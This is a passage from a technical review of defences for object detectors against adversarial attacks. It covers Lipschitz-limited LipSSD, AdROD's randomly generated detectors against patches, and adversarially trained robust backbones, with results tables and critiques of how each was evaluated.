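The size of AIAD's lead over adversarial training is another reason to doubt its scores. Under small steps, Li and colleagues' adversarially trained SSDs scored about 55 on clean images and 20 under the classification attack. If AIAD's scores held up under the same attack, it would beat them by about 22 points on clean images and 30 under attack. To do that, its discriminator would have to tell clean images from faintly perturbed ones even when an attacker is trying to fool it. Li and colleagues' attack, with 20 steps of 2, would be a good first test, and testing budgets of 1, 2 and 4 would show whether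 the category for weak attacks works.

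## LipSSD: limiting the network's sensitivity without adversarial images

LipSSD, which Lébé and colleagues published in July 2026, processes every image with the same weights and trains only on clean images. Unlike RobustDet and AIAD, it has no discriminator that an attacker could try to fool. Its robustness comes from a limit on how much the network's class scores can change when the image changes by a given amount. On VOC, this limit greatly reduces clean accuracy and protects less well than adversarial training. On two datasets with fewer classes, it barely reduces clean accuracy.

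### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a network g is the smallest number L for which

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

holds for every image x and every perturbation δ. If L is 1, a perturbation of length 0.5 can move the outputs by a length of at most 0.5. If L is 100, it may move them by up to 50.

Nobody can compute L exactly for a large network, but multiplying the constants of its layers gives an easy upper bound. For ten layers, the bound is 1,024 if each layer has a constant of 2, and 1 if each has a constant of 1.

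The bound can be much too high. Suppose one layer multiplies its first feature by 3 and its second by 0.5, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 3, so the bound is 9, but the two layers together multiply both features by only 1.5. The gap can be far larger in real networks. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports bounds of about 2,500 for the image classifier AlexNet and 9.67 × 10¹² for another, GoogleNet, while the largest sensitivity measured on sample images was below 0.05 for both.

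A large bound therefore does not show that a network is easy to attack. A small bound does limit the effect of any perturbation, as *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) pointed out. Lébé and colleagues keep the bound small by building the detector from layers whose constants are close to 1.

### Why the margin matters too

A small Lipschitz constant does not make a network robust on its own, as *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) explains. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by its constant L gives it a new constant of 1, but the ranking of the classes stays the same for every image, so the classifier is exactly as easy to fool as before.

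What counts is the margin, the lead of the highest score over the second highest, relative to L. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting guarantee for a classifier:

$$r = \frac{F_1 - F_2}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

Here $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the two highest scores. No perturbation of length r or less can change the label. The formula includes the factor √2 because an attack can lower one score and raise the other at the same time. With L = 1, r is 0.99 for scores of 3.0 and 1.6, but only 0.007 for scores of 3.0 and 2.99.

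A large margin also doesn't show that a classifier is robust if its Lipschitz constant L is unknown. Brau and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary classifier has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 is enough to remove it. On the same image, a classifier with a limited L is guaranteed to keep its prediction under any perturbation smaller than about 0.24. A robust design therefore needs both layers that limit L and training that produces large margins.

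### How LipSSD limits each layer

A convolution's Lipschitz constant is its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any input. The simplest way to limit the constant is to divide the weights by that value, but the layer may still shrink other inputs. If each layer halves some part of the signal, only about 0.1% of that part is left after ten layers, and the network can no longer use it to separate the classes.

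LipSSD instead uses convolutions that are close to orthogonal, which means that they roughly preserve the length of their input. Training adjusts ordinary weights, and on each pass the program converts them:

1. Rearrange the kernel's weights into a matrix M and divide it by its largest singular value.
2. Replace M with $\tfrac{3}{2}M - \tfrac{1}{2}MM^{T}M$ several times. This pushes the singular values towards 1. A value of 0.5, for example, becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 in four rounds.
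3. Multiply the result by a factor that keeps the constant of the whole convolution at 1 or below.

LipSSD also replaces the ReLU layers between SSD's convolutions with GroupSort, an operation from *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) that sorts the values within small groups. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it can erase differences between inputs because it replaces negative values with zero. For example, ReLU turns both (−1, −5) and (−3, −2) into (0, 0), while GroupSort turns them into (−1, −5) and (−2, −3). Sorting also preserves the vector's length because it only reorders the values.

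SSD also shrinks its feature grids by max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window. LipSSD instead takes the square root of the sum of the squared values, so a window with 3, 0, 4 and 0 gives 5 rather than 4. This preserves length only if the windows don't overlap. One pooling layer in VGG16 has overlapping windows, and Lébé and colleagues left it unchanged. Each value in that layer can fall into up to nine windows, so the layer has a constant of √9 = 3 and triples the bound for everything after it.

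LipSSD does not limit the weights of the head that predicts boxes, although that head takes its input from the limited backbone. Box offsets have to be the right size, and limiting how quickly they can change may prevent the head from predicting some of them, whereas a classifier only has to rank the classes correctly, whatever the scale of its scores. Béthune and colleagues argue that the limit does not make classifiers less expressive, but they accept that it does make regression models, which predict numbers, less expressive.

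The constraint also prevents the detector from starting from standard pretrained weights, because these are not orthogonal. Training takes about twice as long as for an ordinary SSD, but detection takes no longer because the finished weights fit into ordinary convolution layers.

### Trading accuracy for robustness with a temperature

Lébé and colleagues control the size of the margins with a temperature τ in the classification loss:

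$$L_{cls}^{\tau} = \frac{1}{\tau}\,CE(\tau f(x),\, y)$$

CE is the usual classification loss. The temperature determines which images influence training most. With two classes, the force with which an image pushes the network to increase its margin m is $1/(1+e^{\tau m})$:

| Lead of the correct class | Force at τ = 1 | Force at τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (wrong label) | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
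| 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.00005 |

At τ = 10, an image with a lead of 1 has almost no influence, so training concentrates on images that the network gets wrong or nearly wrong. This favours accuracy. At τ = 1, easy images keep pushing for larger margins, and the network may give up on some hard images to provide them. An ordinary network could increase all its margins by scaling up its weights, but LipSSD cannot, so the temperature has a lasting effect. (Brau and colleagues divide the scores by the temperature instead of multiplying, so in their notation a higher temperature means more robustness.)

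On VOC, lowering τ reduced clean mAP and raised robust mAP, as expected. Robust mAP rose even under the localisation attack, although τ appears only in the classification loss. Lébé and colleagues suggest that the temperature changes the features the backbone learns, which both heads use.

### SLipSSD, the scaled variant

Preserving the total length of the features has a side effect. When a layer doubles the number of features, each one becomes smaller by a factor of √2 on average. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, corrected this in a network that labels every pixel, by rescaling the features so that their average size stays stable. SLipSSD borrows the correction and multiplies each convolution's output by

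$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{fan-out}}{\text{fan-in}}}$$

For a layer that goes from 64 to 128 channels, the factor is √2. Over several layers the intermediate channel counts cancel out, so from the 3 colour channels of the image to the 512 channels of SSD's finest feature grid, the factors multiply to √(512/3), or about 13. SLipSSD therefore has a much looser limit than LipSSD, and one would expect it to be more accurate and less robust.

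### Results on VOC

Lébé and colleagues tested the detectors with 40 steps of PGD, 100 of DAG and 50 of each TOG attack. The ℓ2 budget was 3, which is about 1.5 steps out of 255 per pixel value if spread evenly. All scores are mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5:

| Attack | SSD | SLipSSD | LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 78.7 | 65.1 | 56.6 |
| Classification | 1.8 | 7.4 | 16.6 |
| Localisation | 2.6 | 16.4 | 33.2 |
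| DAG | 0.0 | 7.0 | 25.7 |
| TOG, false objects | 1.9 | 24.1 | 41.4 |
| TOG, vanishing objects | 2.2 | 19.5 | 37.4 |
| TOG, wrong labels | 1.2 | 40.0 | 52.0 |

LipSSD was trained without adversarial images, yet it retains 29% of its clean accuracy under the most damaging attack, compared with 11% for SLipSSD and 2% for the ordinary SSD. That attack still lowers its accuracy by 40.0 points, and its clean accuracy is already 22.1 points below the ordinary SSD's. By the rough averaging used for RobustDet, LipSSD beats the ordinary SSD only if more than about 60% of images are under the classification attack. For SLipSSD, the threshold is about 71%.

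The unconstrained box head does not seem to be the weak point. LipSSD keeps twice as much accuracy under the localisation attack, which targets that head, as under the classification attack, which targets the constrained head.

The paper does not give PGD's step size, the setting that undid RobustDet's results. The step size probably matters less here, because LipSSD has no discriminator that misses small changes, and its layers are designed to keep gradients from vanishing. It is still worth rerunning the attack with several step sizes.

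### Combining the limit with adversarial training

Since LipSSD changes the layers and adversarial training changes the images, the two can be combined. Lébé and colleagues gave a SLipSSD the same MTD training as their SSD without batch normalisation, and tested the detectors at a budget of 5:

| Attack | SLipSSD alone | SSD with MTD | SLipSSD with MTD | Gain from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
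| None (clean) | 65.1 | 64.1 | 61.2 | −2.9 |
| Classification | 2.7 | 16.8 | 13.2 | −3.6 |
| Localisation | 7.2 | 33.3 | 31.9 | −1.4 |
| DAG | 0.7 | 15.1 | 20.3 | +5.2 |
| TOG, false objects | 8.3 | 32.6 | 36.2 | +3.6 |
| TOG, vanishing objects | 7.3 | 33.1 | 34.7 | +1.6 |
| TOG, wrong labels | 13.6 | 38.4 | 53.7 | +15.3 |

The first two columns of scores show that the limit is a poor substitute for adversarial training on VOC. The two detectors are about equally accurate on clean images, but the adversarially trained one is far more robust under every attack. LipSSD also compares poorly with the adversarially trained SSD. At a budget of 3, LipSSD scored 16.6 under the classification attack and 33.2 under the localisation attack, while the adversarially trained SSD scored slightly higher even at a budget of 5. Its clean score was also 7.5 points above LipSSD's.

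The combination loses a little under the two attacks that MTD uses in training and gains under the four it does not use, which supports the claim that the limit helps against unfamiliar attacks. But the headline gain of 15 points comes from one attack, and the gains under the other three average 3.5 points. An attacker who knows the detector would pick the most damaging attack, which is DAG for the SSD with MTD (leaving 15.1 mAP) and the classification attack for the combination (leaving 13.2 mAP). In these tests, the limit does not help against such an attacker, and its benefit is that the detector's robustness is more even across attacks.

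### Why the clean cost nearly vanishes on KITTI and LARD

Lébé and colleagues also trained the detectors on two datasets from safety-critical settings. KITTI consists of street scenes with cars, cyclists and pedestrians. LARD consists of simulated views from landing aircraft, usually with a single small runway to find. At an ℓ2 budget of 1, the results were:

| Dataset | Detector | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | TOG, vanishing objects |
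|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| KITTI | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 63.8 | 76.3 |
| KITTI | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| LARD | SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 16.0 |
| LARD | SLipSSD | 95.4 | 17.2 | 15.4 | 24.4 |
| LARD | LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 | 47.7 |

LipSSD loses 3.0 points of clean accuracy on KITTI and 0.3 on LARD, while SLipSSD loses none. Based on these figures, SLipSSD is a better choice than an ordinary SSD no matter how rare attacks are.

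The high robust scores on KITTI are partly due to a weak attack. Lébé and colleagues enlarged these images to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. Enlarging a 300-pixel image to that size multiplies the ℓ2 norm of any pattern in it by 3.4, so a budget of 1 corresponds to only about 0.3 at the size used for VOC. Even the ordinary SSD kept 22.9 mAP at this budget. When they raised the budget to 3 on KITTI, LipSSD's score under the localisation attack fell from 70.4 to 48.9, and the ordinary SSD's fell from 27.5 to 7.0.

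The mild attack cannot explain the clean scores. Lébé and colleagues suspect that robustness is harder to achieve on a dataset like VOC. Theory gives this some support, since Béthune and colleagues proved that a classifier with a constant of 1 can separate classes without error if they lie at least some fixed distance apart. Runways and background, or cars and pedestrians, are probably easier to separate by a wide margin than VOC's cats and dogs or cows and sheep. The larger images may also help, because they increase the distance between an object and its background.

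Starting weights are another likely cause. *ScratchDet* reported a clean VOC score of 67.6 for an SSD trained from random weights without batch normalisation, only 2.5 points above SLipSSD. If the ordinary SSD started from pretrained weights, as is usual, most of SLipSSD's 13.6-point clean loss on VOC could come from starting without them. But KITTI has only about 5,000 training images, compared with 16,000 for VOC, and SLipSSD lost no clean accuracy there, so pretraining cannot matter equally for every task. Training the ordinary SSD from random weights on all three datasets would show how much of the loss comes from the limit itself.

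The approach also works on a second detector, FCOS, which predicts boxes from each grid cell without default boxes. On KITTI, limiting the network's sensitivity lowered clean mAP by 4.0 points but raised mAP under the classification attack from 35.1 to 69.0. On LARD, it lowered clean mAP by 7.7 points and raised mAP under the classification attack from 16.0 to 67.1, although the localisation attack still reduced the limited version's mAP to 37.4.

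### Why a gap remains, and why there is no guarantee

LipSSD's clean score on LARD is almost perfect, but its score under attack is over 70 points lower. The attacks used 1,000 of the roughly 52,000 test images, so the two scores come from different samples. Limiting L slows the loss of accuracy under attack but does not stop it. With L = 1, a perturbation of length 3 can reduce the lead of one class over another by up to 3√2, or about 4.2. For the coarser feature grids, which come after the overlapping pooling layer, the bound allows three times as much. The bound does not protect an object with a smaller lead, and an attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on a few such objects.

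For a classifier, the margin at least gives a guaranteed radius for each image. Massena and colleagues extended this to segmentation, where the network labels each pixel. Every correctly labelled pixel k has its own radius $r_k$, and an attack that changes the labels of a set of pixels must satisfy

$$\sum_k r_k^2 \le \varepsilon^2$$

The worst case comes from sorting the pixels from least to most robust and counting how many fit into the budget. With radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and a budget of 0.4, the squares of the first three radii sum to 0.14, which is below the squared budget of 0.16. Adding the fourth would exceed it, so at most three pixels can change.

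Detection has no such simple count. The final boxes depend on a confidence threshold and on non-maximum suppression, and both can turn a tiny change in a score into a different output. Suppose two overlapping boxes on the same dog have scores of 0.80 and 0.79, and IoUs with the true box of 0.60 and 0.45. Non-maximum suppression keeps the first, which is correct. If an attack raises the second score by 0.02, the second box survives instead and counts as a false positive, even though the network still classifies both boxes as dog. A guarantee would have to cover such cases and also the box positions, which come from a head whose sensitivity is not limited.

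Even if someone worked out a guarantee, it might be weak for small objects. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, Massena and colleagues guaranteed that at least 81.8% of pixels would keep their correct labels at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. For the class "person", which covers few pixels, the guaranteed IoU fell from 47.4 without an attack to 3.8 at the same budget.

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) provides a certified guarantee against ℓ2 attacks without retraining the detector. It runs an existing detector on many noisy copies of an image and takes the median of the outputs. According to Lébé and colleagues, this took 2,000 passes per image. At that rate, a detector that normally handles 20 images per second would need 100 seconds for one. LipSSD needs only one pass, but its robustness is measured, not guaranteed.

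### Gabor layers, which do rely on adversarial training

Another architectural defence changes only the first layer. In *Adversarial defenses for object detectors based on Gabor convolutional layers*, Amirkhani and Karimi (2021) replaced it with a layer of Gabor filters, which are wave patterns that fade out from the centre and respond to edges at a particular angle. An ordinary 7 × 7 filter has 49 free weights, while a Gabor filter has only a few parameters, such as width, wavelength and angle. The layer can therefore learn fewer patterns, which might make it harder to exploit.

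*Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* uses an idea related to LipSSD's and tests it in image classifiers. It derives a formula for the Lipschitz constant of Gabor layers and uses it to limit the layers' sensitivity during training.

Lébé and colleagues list Gabor filters among the alternatives to adversarial training, and *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) credits the filters with the added robustness. However, Amirkhani and Karimi also trained every detector on adversarial images and tested it on the same kinds of attack. Their SSD scored 76.0 on clean VOC images, 0.1 points below the undefended version, and averaged 43.9 over six attacks, compared with 1.3 without the defence. They give no scores for the Gabor layer alone or the adversarial training alone, so it is unclear how much the layer contributes.

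The scores themselves may also be unreliable. Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Li and colleagues' SSDs by more than 20 points at ε = 8, so a drop of 0.1 would be remarkable. Amirkhani and Karimi appear to have made the adversarial images before training the defended detectors. If the test images also came from attacks on the undefended detectors, the scores measure resistance to those attacks, not to attacks on the defended detectors. For one additional attack, each of the five detectors has the same reported score on VOC as on COCO, to two decimal places, so at least one set of scores must be wrong.

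## AdROD: generating new detector weights for each video frame

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for self-driving cars designed to resist adversarial patches, printed patterns that hide an object such as a stop sign from a detector. Like RobustDet, it changes its weights while it runs. RobustDet sets its weights to suit the image, but AdROD draws them at random so that an attacker cannot know which detector will process the next frame. AdROD trains only on clean images.

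Security engineers call this a moving target defence. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) gives the example of computers that keep changing their network addresses. It describes choosing randomly among three to six known networks as a weak form of this defence, because an attacker may find one image that fools them all. AdROD generates new networks instead.

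### Generating weights from random numbers

A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. It takes a vector z of random numbers as input, and each new z produces a different set of weights. *Generating Neural Networks with Neural Networks* (2018) used a hypernetwork to generate 100 image classifiers, and found that an adversarial image made against a single classifier was less likely to fool the group. In *HyperGAN* (2019), images that fooled one generated classifier fooled only 50% to 70% of a larger group. Two of AdROD's developers had worked on *Sardino* (2022), which uses hypernetworks to protect image classifiers.

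Detectors are harder to generate because they have so many weights. For YOLO-small, a one-stage detector, an ordinary hypernetwork needs 635 million parameters, 88 times as many as the detector itself. AdROD therefore keeps the weights Θ of a trained detector and generates only an update to them:

$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA$$

If a layer's weights form a b × a matrix, B is a b × r matrix and A is an r × a matrix. Wu and colleagues chose a small rank, r = 4, so for a layer of 256 × 256 weights, the hypernetwork outputs 2,048 numbers instead of 65,536. The whole hypernetwork has about 10 million parameters, 1.6% of the usual number. A rank of 32 gave the best clean accuracy, but higher ranks made the detectors less robust.

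Training generates three detectors at a time and minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_{det,k} + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\gamma_n^2$$

Here K is the number of detectors, N is the number of updated layers, and $\gamma_n$ is the average absolute correlation between the detectors' weights in layer n. The second term encourages the detectors to differ. Since they all share Θ, their weights stay highly correlated unless the updates are large. If the updates are independent and vary as much as Θ does, the correlation is still 0.5. Clean accuracy fell sharply when Wu and colleagues raised β, probably because the larger updates overrode what the original detector had learned.

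### Giving each detector its own shuffled image

Different weights alone did not stop the patches. AdROD therefore also uses z to rearrange the image:

1. Average z down to 16 numbers and rank them. The ranking gives an order for 16 pixels.
2. Cut the image into blocks of 4 × 4 pixels and rearrange the red values in each block in that order.
3. Do the same for green and blue, with the order shifted by one place in opposite directions.

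Because the same z produces both the weights and the shuffling order, each detector learns to find objects in images shuffled in its own way. A patch that fools one detector is shuffled differently for the others.

Wu and colleagues tested the two parts against SysAdv, a patch attack on stop signs. In this test, the system ran ten detectors and kept every box any of them found. The attack success rate is the share of images in which the detector misses the attacked object, mislabels it or places its box badly.

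| Version | Attack success rate (%) | Clean mAP@50 on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended YOLO-small | 72.8 | 56.2 |
| Undefended, with shuffled images | 83.4 | 13.2 |
| Different weights only | 61.3 | 54.4 |
| Shuffling only, with training | 49.8 | 47.6 |
| Both | 19.5 | 42.4 |

The two parts together help far more than either does alone, but they reduce clean mAP by 13.8 points, partly because keeping every box from ten detectors also keeps all their false boxes.

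### AdROD-I: continuous protection

AdROD's first mode, AdROD-I, recovers most of the lost clean accuracy by checking where the detectors disagree. A patch seldom fools all ten detectors equally, so their scores for a hidden object tend to vary. Their scores for a false object tend to be similar. For each frame, AdROD-I works as follows:

1. Run ten generated detectors, each on its own shuffled image.
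2. At each candidate box position, compute the variance of the ten objectness scores.
3. Keep boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5. Keep less confident boxes only at the ten positions with the highest variance.
4. Run the original detector on the unshuffled image and merge the results. Where both find the same object, use the original detector's box, which is usually more accurate.

Suppose four detectors give a patched stop sign a score of 0.45 and the other six give it 0.05, so the variance is about 0.04. If five detectors give a shadow 0.40 and the other five give it 0.44, the variance is only 0.0004. AdROD-I would probably keep the sign and drop the shadow, although the shadow has the higher average score.

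With this rule, clean mAP@50 is 54.1, only 2.1 points below the undefended detector. However, AdROD-I takes 13 times as long per image as the undefended detector. It processes 5.4 images per second on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for vehicles and robots, so a car at 40 km/h travels about 2 metres between images.

### AdROD-II: protection on demand

The second mode, AdROD-II, normally runs only the original detector and a tracker, which predicts each object's position and size from its earlier movement. Objects that leave the scene naturally tend to shrink or slide out of view first, so a large, nearby sign that suddenly vanishes is suspicious. If the sign stays missing for three frames, AdROD-II starts generating detectors. It runs them one at a time until it recovers the missing object.

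Without an attack, this mode adds about 3% to the running time. During an attack, it takes about five times as long as the undefended detector and processes 13.9 images per second on average. However, it cannot react to an object that a patch has hidden from the start, because the tracker never began following that object and so cannot lose track of it. Wu and colleagues suggest running the generated detectors periodically as a fallback.

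### Tests with patches

The main comparison uses ten kinds of patch, added digitally to COCO photographs and to the group's own images. The table shows success rates in percent for one attack per type of object, and running time relative to the undefended detector.

| Defence | Clean mAP@50 | Running time | Stop sign | Person | Traffic light | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2 | 1.0 | 72.8 | 68.5 | 72.9 | 86.8 |
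| JPEG compression | 53.7 | 6.7 | 75.1 | 67.4 | 76.5 | 88.1 |
| LGS | 47.2 | 1.1 | 52.1 | 56.3 | 35.1 | 66.7 |
| SAC | 55.8 | 5.6 | 72.8 | 63.5 | 13.1 | 53.4 |
| ObjectSeeker | 55.7 | 96.6 | 65.1 | 52.4 | 51.2 | 87.3 |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 53.9 | 1.0 | 19.0 | 67.6 | 48.3 | 50.4 |
| AdROD-I | 54.1 | 13.1 | 19.5 | 17.2 | 20.2 | 28.8 |

JPEG compression, LGS and SAC are meant to clean the image before detection. LGS smooths areas where pixel values change sharply, and SAC uses a second network to find and remove patches. ObjectSeeker runs the detector many times with different parts of the image masked.

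All ten patches had their lowest or second-lowest attack success rate against AdROD-I. Adversarial training on stop signs did better than AdROD-I against all four stop-sign patches, at a thirteenth of the running time, but worse against the other six, which shows the danger of training on one kind of object. Wu and colleagues did not train a detector on patches for all four kinds of object, so the results do not show that AdROD beats adversarial training in general. All the patches in this comparison were also optimised against the undefended detector, so none of the defences faced an adaptive attack.

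In an outdoor test, a vehicle carrying a camera approached a stop sign with a printed patch on it, starting from 20 metres away. The undefended detector missed the sign in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. Over the whole approach, the attack succeeded in 2.5% of frames against AdROD-I and 5.8% against AdROD-II.

The defence was less effective in recordings from a vehicle security contest, where a wide-angle camera made the sign look smaller. One patch succeeded in 75.9% of frames against the undefended detector, 31.0% against AdROD-I and 34.5% against AdROD-II. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 29 frames, so the difference between the two modes means little.

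AdROD also worked on Faster R-CNN. With only two generated detectors, AdROD-I cut the success rate of the outdoor attack from 63.5% to 9.0%, but also lowered clean mAP@50 from 25.2 to 22.3.

Wu and colleagues also drove a simulated car towards a patched stop sign. With either mode, the car never missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, AdROD-I missed none and AdROD-II missed a few. The simulated system processed 20 images per second, faster than AdROD-I can run on the Jetson, but AdROD-I also missed no stops when the group lowered the rate to 5.

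### An attacker who knows the generator

Generating new detectors for every frame prevents an attacker from copying the current one in time. But the attacker may not need to. Anyone who has the hypernetwork can generate their own detectors and look for a patch that works against most of them. The standard method, which Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe, averages the gradient over n random draws. For a loss L, this gives

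$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\left[L(f_r(x),y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x),y)$$

where $f_{r_i}$ is the detector from the i-th draw. A vast number of possible draws is not much protection in itself. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an image that fools a moderate number of draws often fools new ones too. In *DRIFT* (2025), for instance, an attack of this kind reduced BaRT, a defence that applies random transformations to the image, to below 10% accuracy on two classifiers.

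Wu and colleagues did test AdROD-I against such an attacker, who knows everything except the random vectors. The attack averages its loss over the original detector and either two or ten generated ones:

| What the attacker has | Generated detectors in the attack | Success against undefended detector (%) | Success against AdROD-I (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector only | 0 | 72.8 | 19.5 |
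| Weights from past draws | 2 | 62.5 | 24.1 |
| Weights from past draws | 10 | 32.6 | 18.4 |
| Hypernetwork | 2 | 62.1 | 25.7 |
| Hypernetwork | 10 | 22.2 | 15.3 |
| Both | 2 | 62.8 | 24.5 |
| Both | 10 | 23.4 | 16.9 |

Knowing the generator raises the attack's success rate from 19.5% to at most 25.7%, but this small increase may reflect a weak attack rather than a strong defence. A patch trained on ten generated detectors should work better against new ones than a patch trained on two, because ten represent the hypernetwork's output better. Instead it worked worse, and it succeeded less often than the ordinary patch, which ignores the hypernetwork.

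Wu and colleagues explain that a single patch that hides an object from more detectors is harder to find. That is plausible, but an attacker could run the search for longer or restart it many times. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends doubling the number of attack steps to check that the success rate has stopped rising, but Wu and colleagues report no such check.

The attack may also target the wrong score. AdROD-I keeps a box if any detector gives it a score of at least 0.3, so the attacker has to lower the highest score, not the average. Suppose two detectors give a sign scores of 0.5 and 0. The average is 0.25, but AdROD-I still finds the sign. If both give it 0.28, the average is higher, but AdROD-I misses the sign. An attacker minimising the average would therefore choose the first outcome, in which the attack fails.

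In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) found a related problem in defences that pick one classifier at random for each image. They proved that for linear classifiers, an attack on the average loss can miss harmful perturbations. On CIFAR-10, a defence that chose randomly between two classifiers had seemed about 15 points more robust than a single adversarially trained classifier, but it was less robust under an attack designed for such ensembles. Their attack would not transfer directly to AdROD-I, which runs ten detectors at once, but an attack that targets the highest score would be a natural next test.

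A second adaptive attack on AdROD-I also tried to make the detectors agree, so that the hidden object would not stand out. It did worse than the first. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the attack's two goals. But a patch that hid the object from every detector would achieve both, so the attack may again have failed because its search was too weak to find one.

### Whether the randomness helps

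AdROD's robustness could come from keeping its random draws secret or from running ten different detectors on shuffled images. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues separated the two effects in three classifier defences by fixing the random numbers. Two defences stayed about as robust, while the third's accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67%.

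The same experiment would be useful for AdROD. If an attacker who knew the ten detectors still could not hide the sign, either secrecy would be unnecessary or the attack would be too weak. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 patch defences and found that random or complex ones held up relatively well against adaptive attacks. The researchers explain that attacks on such defences are harder to optimise, which also makes a high score for a random defence hard to trust.

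Drawing new weights for each frame can even help an attacker who needs the detector to fail only once. If the detector has a 74.3% chance of finding a sign in each frame, independently of the other frames, it has only a 5% chance of finding the sign in all of ten frames. New weights hinder an attacker who needs a run of failures, because the chance of five misses in a row is about 0.1%. The simulated car began to brake after three detections within a short time, at least two of them in consecutive frames, so the attacker needed a long run of misses.

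This calculation holds only if the misses depend on the draw. The 25.7% could also mean that the patch always works on a quarter of the images and never on the rest, so a car could miss the same sign frame after frame. Distinguishing these cases would require testing each image with many draws. *Stochastic Security* (2020) similarly calls for evaluators to average over enough draws before calling an attack successful. Wu and colleagues average over draws when they make the patch, but they don't report repeated draws for each image in the test, or error bars.

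### Why patch results differ from whole-image results

AdROD-I's success rates cannot be compared with RobustDet's scores at ε = 8, because the attackers work under different limits and neither is simply stronger. A whole-image attacker can change every pixel by at most a small amount. A patch attacker can use any printable colour, but only within a small area, such as a 60 × 60 patch that covers less than 1% of a 640 × 640 pixel image. The patch also has to work from different distances and in different light, whereas a whole-image attack is usually tailored to one digital image.

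The scores also measure different things. An attack success rate of 19.5% means the detector correctly found the attacked object in 80.5% of images. This is not equivalent to a robust mAP of 80.5, because mAP also depends on all the other objects and on false boxes.

Robustness to one kind of attack may not carry over to another. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a Faster R-CNN that Li and colleagues had adversarially trained on whole-image perturbations with a budget of 4. Its average precision for the class "person" was 93.7 when simulated people wore clothes with random patterns. The training helped against a pattern optimised against an undefended detector, which reduced the score to 62.7, but a pattern optimised against the trained detector itself reduced it to 6.0. LGS and SAC, two of the defences in Wu and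 colleagues' comparison, scored below 1 even against the pattern made for the undefended detector. Clothes cover much more of an object than most patches, so they would also be a harder test for AdROD.

Wu and colleagues assume the attacker cannot alter the digital image, and they report no tests of whole-image attacks. AdROD-I would probably have a low mAP under such an attack, because when it merges the results it keeps boxes that only the original, undefended detector found. A whole-image attack could therefore fill the output with false objects even if the generated detectors resisted it completely.

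## Adversarial training from a robust backbone

RobustDet, LipSSD and AdROD all change the detector's design. Li and colleagues, who overturned RobustDet's results, argued for keeping the design and changing the initial weights. Their detectors start with a backbone already trained to classify adversarial images. On VOC at ε = 8, this raised Faster R-CNN's mAP from 58.5 to 69.7 on clean images and from 19.0 to 32.2 under the classification attack, which used the same small steps that had reduced RobustDet to 0.7. The detector has no discriminator to fool and is no larger or slower than an ordinary one.

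### Why the starting weights matter

A detector's backbone usually comes from a classifier trained on clean ImageNet photographs. Many of the features it learned there change a lot under a small perturbation, so adversarial training of the detector has to replace them while also teaching the head to find objects.

Detection datasets are small for adversarial training. VOC has about 16,000 training images and COCO about 118,000, while ImageNet has more than a million. If the main limit on robustness is a lack of training data, as Tramèr suspected for classifiers, it makes sense to learn robust features on ImageNet first. A more stable backbone should also protect both classification and box prediction, since they depend on the same features.

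*FROD* (2023) proposed much the same approach a few months later. It criticises earlier defences for acquiring robustness from scratch and instead puts the backbone of a robust classifier into the detector, which takes little more computation than ordinary training.

### The recipe

The method has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on adversarial ImageNet images, or take one that someone else has trained, and load its backbone into the detector.
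2. Train the whole detector on adversarial images from the detection dataset.
3. During this training, keep the backbone's learning rate at a tenth of the rate for the rest of the detector.

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. The head starts from random weights, so it needs large updates. Its early errors also produce large but rather uninformative gradients for the backbone, and at the full learning rate these could destroy the robust features before the head has learned to use them.

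To save time, Li and colleagues used "free" adversarial training, as the CWAT group had done. The saving comes from how a network computes gradients. A backward pass starts at the loss and works back through the layers to the image. On the way it produces the gradient for every weight, and at the end it can produce the gradient for every pixel. Ordinary adversarial training uses only half of this. Its attack steps need the pixel gradients and discard the weight gradients, while its training step does the opposite. Free training uses both halves of each pass:

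$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_S\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\big), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L$$

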